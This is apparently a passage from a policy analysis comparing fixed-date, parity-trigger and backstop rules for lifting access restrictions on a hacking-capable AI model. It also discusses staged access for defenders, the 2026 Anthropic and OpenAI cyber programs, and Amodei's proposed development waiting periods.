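The trigger does the least harm if lifting the restriction a month early is more than two-thirds as harmful as lifting it a month late. The fixed date does the least harm if a month early is less than half as harmful, and the backstop version does the least harm between those thresholds. For a model that could help someone attack a hospital, a month early is probably several times as harmful as a month late, so the trigger is clearly better. A fixed date that is never early would have to be month 12, which would be 4.3 months late on average.

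These results depend on a fast judge. If lifting the restrictions a month early is as bad as lifting them a month late, the fixed seven-month date does as well as a trigger with a judging delay of about 2.7 months. If the delay were 16 months, the average in the export cases of the 1980s, the fixed date would be far better. The example also favors the trigger by assuming that the judge never finds parity by mistake.

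A trigger has an advantage over a fixed date because nobody can yet forecast precisely when rivals will catch up. If everyone knew that parity would arrive in month 7, a seven-month limit would be perfect and a trigger would only add two months of delay. But AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail in hacking fell substantially within a year, so a drafter who relied on the older figure would have set the date too late.

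### Planning, cost and manipulation

With a fixed date, a software company knows from the first day how long it has to repair its products, and a security firm knows when it can start selling a service built on M. Under the trigger, the restriction could end at any time from month 6 to month 14. The backstop narrows this range to months 6 to 9, which may be its most useful effect.

A fixed date also costs almost nothing to run. A trigger needs private test questions, staff who can run them and continued access to M. A backstop limits this expense because the judge can stop comparing models once the restriction ends.

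Nobody can bring a fixed date forward by training a rival model, or push it back by hiding one. A backstop gives a parity trigger some of the same protection. Suppose the rule counts closed models, a company privately matches M in month 4, and the next match will come in month 12. By staying silent, the company keeps M restricted until month 14 instead of month 6, a gain of eight months. With the nine-month backstop, the restrictions end in month 9, so the company gains only three months. The backstop also reduces what M's developer could gain by helping a rival catch up.

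People can still lobby over a fixed date, both when it is set and when it is about to arrive. A few satellite conditions outlasted NOAA's three-year limit because the Defense Secretary asked to keep them. A fixed date is a weak limit if an official can extend it without giving reasons.

### Which rule each party would choose

| Party | Likely first choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded users | Fixed date | Shortest average wait, ending on a known day |
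| Vetted defenders | Trigger | Attackers never get M before they have an equal model |
| A restricted developer that wants to sell M widely | Fixed date | General sale after 7 months, against an average of 9.7 |
| Developers of open-weight rivals | Trigger | Two months of selling a match while M is still restricted, against an average of one |
| A government worried mainly about attacks | Trigger | No early months |

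The trigger with a backstop is everyone's second choice. Its average length is eight months, and its averages for length, early months and late months all fall between those of the other two options. That makes it a natural compromise, although different odds could change the ranking.

Vetted defenders also have a self-interested reason to like the trigger. Axios noted that security companies with access might build products that companies without it can't match. So a vetted company may sincerely want more time to fix flaws and also like having fewer competitors.

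Excluded users may care more about how long they go without any equally good tool than about when the restriction ends. If they can use the open-weight model once it appears, they wait 4, 7 or 7 months under the fixed date, an average of 6, and 4, 7 or 12 months under the trigger, an average of 7.7. The trigger never gives excluded users the capability sooner than the open-weight developer does, so it only adds a choice between two models of about the same strength.

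### Fairness to excluded users

Under a parity trigger, excluded users wait for an event they usually can't predict or influence. A hospital in Ohio might get M next month or next year, depending on how a training run goes in Beijing. The hospital bears the whole risk that parity comes late, though it did nothing to create the danger the restriction addresses.

But a fixed date can be unfair too, because it may keep the hospital out for months after criminals have an equal model. With a trigger, the hospital can at least be told that it has to wait because nobody outside the vetted group has the capability yet. That is a better explanation than a date, because it's connected to the purpose of the restriction. It's more useful if the judge regularly publishes rivals' scores and a forecast, so that excluded users can make rough plans.

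How the developer chooses its vetted users probably matters more to fairness than how the restriction ends. According to Axios, organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and in June the company still had no timeline for a formal program. That favors organizations with good contacts. Just Security pointed out that poorly funded organizations such as schools, hospitals and utilities were not in the early programs, and that European allies felt sidelined. A rule could require the developer to publish its criteria, decide on every application within a few weeks and explain any refusal, so that excluded users could do more than wait.

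### If defenders wait for parity, so do attackers

The most serious objection to a parity trigger is that most defenders would get M only when an equal model is available to everyone, and so no sooner than attackers do.

If parity comes in month T and a defender gets M in month a, the defender has T − a months of preparation time before the capability is available without safeguards. In the example, a company vetted on the first day has 4, 7 or 12 months, depending on when parity comes. A hospital that gets M through the trigger has minus two months, because it gets M two months after parity, or zero if it can use the open-weight model immediately.

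Excluded defenders benefit indirectly from the work of vetted ones. If Microsoft uses M to fix Windows, every hospital running Windows can install the patch. But Just Security notes that organizations have long taken weeks to months to install patches, and that some old systems never receive any. Patching Windows also doesn't fix flaws in software that a hospital wrote itself.

The seven-month limit has the same problem, since it also opens M to defenders and attackers on the same day. Any rule that moves straight from a small vetted group to the general public has this problem. The drafter has to decide separately when to vet more defenders and when to stop requiring vetting. Parity is a sensible test for ending the requirement, but it comes too late to decide when to vet more defenders.

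The policy researcher Helen Toner made the underlying argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She observes that the most advanced model costs more to train each year, while the cost of reproducing any given level of ability falls quickly. Permanently keeping a fixed capability, such as the ability to hack a power grid, away from criminals would therefore require controls that grew more intrusive and less effective over time. She proposes treating the gap between the leading models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period for society to prepare for capabilities it knows are coming.

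Toner's buffer can be longer than preparation time, because it begins when people can clearly forecast a capability, perhaps before any defender has the model. Much of the work she suggests doesn't need the model. Governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure or plan how to recover from a major attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) earlier grouped such measures by whether they avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy the damage.

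Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer: modestly delaying the spread of a capability, and forecasting it sooner. A restriction on M delays the spread only a little, since it can't stop another company from building an equal model. OpenAI did some early forecasting on August 7, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that the company could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before and was more than three weeks from being ready to release the model.

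Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* adds a political reason to use the time well. It argues that governments that fail to invest in resilience may later feel forced into more burdensome and less effective restrictions.

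### Admitting defenders in stages

A staged rule widens vetted access as rival models approach parity with M, and ends vetting only when they reach it. Makers of widely used software might get M on the first day. Hospitals, utilities and allied governments might get it somewhat later, and then any security professional who passes an identity check.

Suppose hospitals need three months with M before parity to find and repair their worst flaws. If the developer admits them in month 1, they have enough time even if parity comes in month 4. If it admits them in month 4, they have enough time in two cases out of three. If it waits for parity, they never have enough time. The developer should therefore decide whom to admit based on the earliest plausible date for parity, not the average.

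The rule could tie the stages to rivals' scores instead of a forecast. Say M scores 80 on the agreed test, and vetting ends when an open-weight model reaches 75. Hospitals might get access when the best open-weight model reaches 55, and individual security professionals when it reaches 65. If open-weight models gained five points a month, hospitals would have four months to prepare before vetting ends, and the professionals would have two.

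Progress isn't that smooth, however. GLM-5.3 came out about a month after Kimi K3 and beat it by more than 20 points on ExploitBench. A jump like that could pass several stages at once and leave the later groups no time. Each stage should therefore also have a deadline so that, for example, hospitals get access in month 1 even if rivals have hardly improved.

Admitting more organizations increases the risk of a leak. If each had, hypothetically, an independent 0.1% chance of letting an outsider use its account, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with 50 organizations, 18% with 200 and 63% with 1,000. A developer can close a stolen account, though it can't shut off stolen weights. Still, it could give later groups narrower access, such as the scan-only access in Claude Security.

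### How Anthropic and OpenAI widened access in 2026

Both companies widened vetted access in roughly this way during 2026, though neither tied its stages to a published forecast of parity. When the US government relaxed its June order, it also let defenders use Mythos 5 again before Fable 5 went back on sale, as Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*.

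In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, said the model would soon be in partners' security tools, and started a $35 million fund for open-source software. The larger change came on October 6, when Anthropic set up three levels of access that security teams could apply for, each including Mythos 5.1 (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Two days later, it announced free, regular scans for open-source projects that asked for them, and a program to send models and engineers to the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

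OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* described two tiers, Blue and Red, and a model called GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved users. When OpenAI prepared to release Astra in September, it planned to offer the most advanced hacking functions first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue. Two days after OpenAI announced that plan, its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. No expiry rule can replace this support, because a hospital without security staff gains little from permission to use M.

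These programs were an improvement on access for only 50 hand-picked organizations, but some of the wider access probably came late. If GLM-5.3 counts as a match for Mythos Preview, a team that got Mythos through the October expansion started more than five weeks behind the attackers. The verification program had existed in a narrower form since the spring, so some of those teams already had other help.

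Early access wasn't enough for Glasswing's first partners either. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that they had found many flaws but that risk had not yet fallen enough. A staged rule should therefore measure preparation both by how long defenders have had the model and by how many important systems have been repaired.

### Combining a trigger with a date

With the nine-month backstop in the example, the restriction ends when rivals catch up or after nine months, whichever comes first. The weakness of this rule is that, in the example's slow case, it opens M three months before misusers have an equal model.

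One extension would fix that. Suppose that when the backstop arrives, the judge can add three months by publishing evidence that no rival is close. The restriction then ends in month 6, 9 or 12, which is 1.3 months late on average and never early. The result is this good only because the extension happens to end when parity arrives, but a single extension with published reasons seems a good default. It resembles the renewals in satellite licensing, but over a much shorter period.

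Ending the restriction at the *later* of two events guarantees a minimum period. With a seven-month minimum, the restriction in the example would end in month 7, 9 or 14, an average of 2.3 months late. A minimum can protect against a hasty finding that a rival has caught up. A three-month minimum would have kept Mythos Preview restricted in April, when GPT-5.5 appeared to match it on AISI's expert tasks. But a minimum can't guarantee preparation time, because if an open-weight model matches M in month 4, attackers have the capability from then on, whatever the developer does.

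A trigger that only starts a review leaves more to the judge. This makes sense when lifting a restriction by mistake could be catastrophic, but it can greatly prolong the restriction. If each review had a 50% chance of renewing the restriction for three months, there would be one renewal on average, and the restriction would end on average five months after parity instead of two. Limiting the number of renewals would prevent the longest delays.

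The developer could also end the access restriction at parity but keep monitoring. Anyone could then use M for exploit development, while the developer watched for attacks and banned the people behind them. Opening M too early would do less harm, so E would fall. If E fell below half of L in the example, the plain seven-month date would become the least harmful rule.

Monitoring also burdens honest users. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, and that a task flagged through its API would halt. A security firm might gain access to the model and still have its work repeatedly interrupted. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, which could let most customers work with fewer interruptions, provided that people can contest the label.

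### Amodei's waiting period

In a November 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposed that Congress set "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait a fixed period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. The wait would restrict the company's own research but not which customers could use the model.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Amodei said it might get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, notes that the company can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait.

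Because the aim is to slow development, a fixed period works better than a parity trigger, which would release each company when a rival caught up, just when the race was closest. But a fixed period still requires measurement, because somebody has to decide whether a new model is enough of an advance for the wait to apply.

The wait may also achieve less than its length suggests. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested it in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers kept using the previous model, which was only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) called the 14-day offer badly inadequate.

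Anthropic's other two November delays end in different ways. The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by six weeks, and paused general releases until its misuse classifiers improve (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Customers waiting for those releases can't tell how long the pause will last, and they can't track its progress through rivals' scores, as they could under a parity trigger.

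Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes starting the clock at public release instead, so that a company could use a model to build its successor only after the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. The public version could keep its safeguards, so Anthropic could satisfy the rule for Mythos by selling Fable. Each month that a developer held a model back would also delay its next one, giving it a strong reason to finish the safeguards and release the model.
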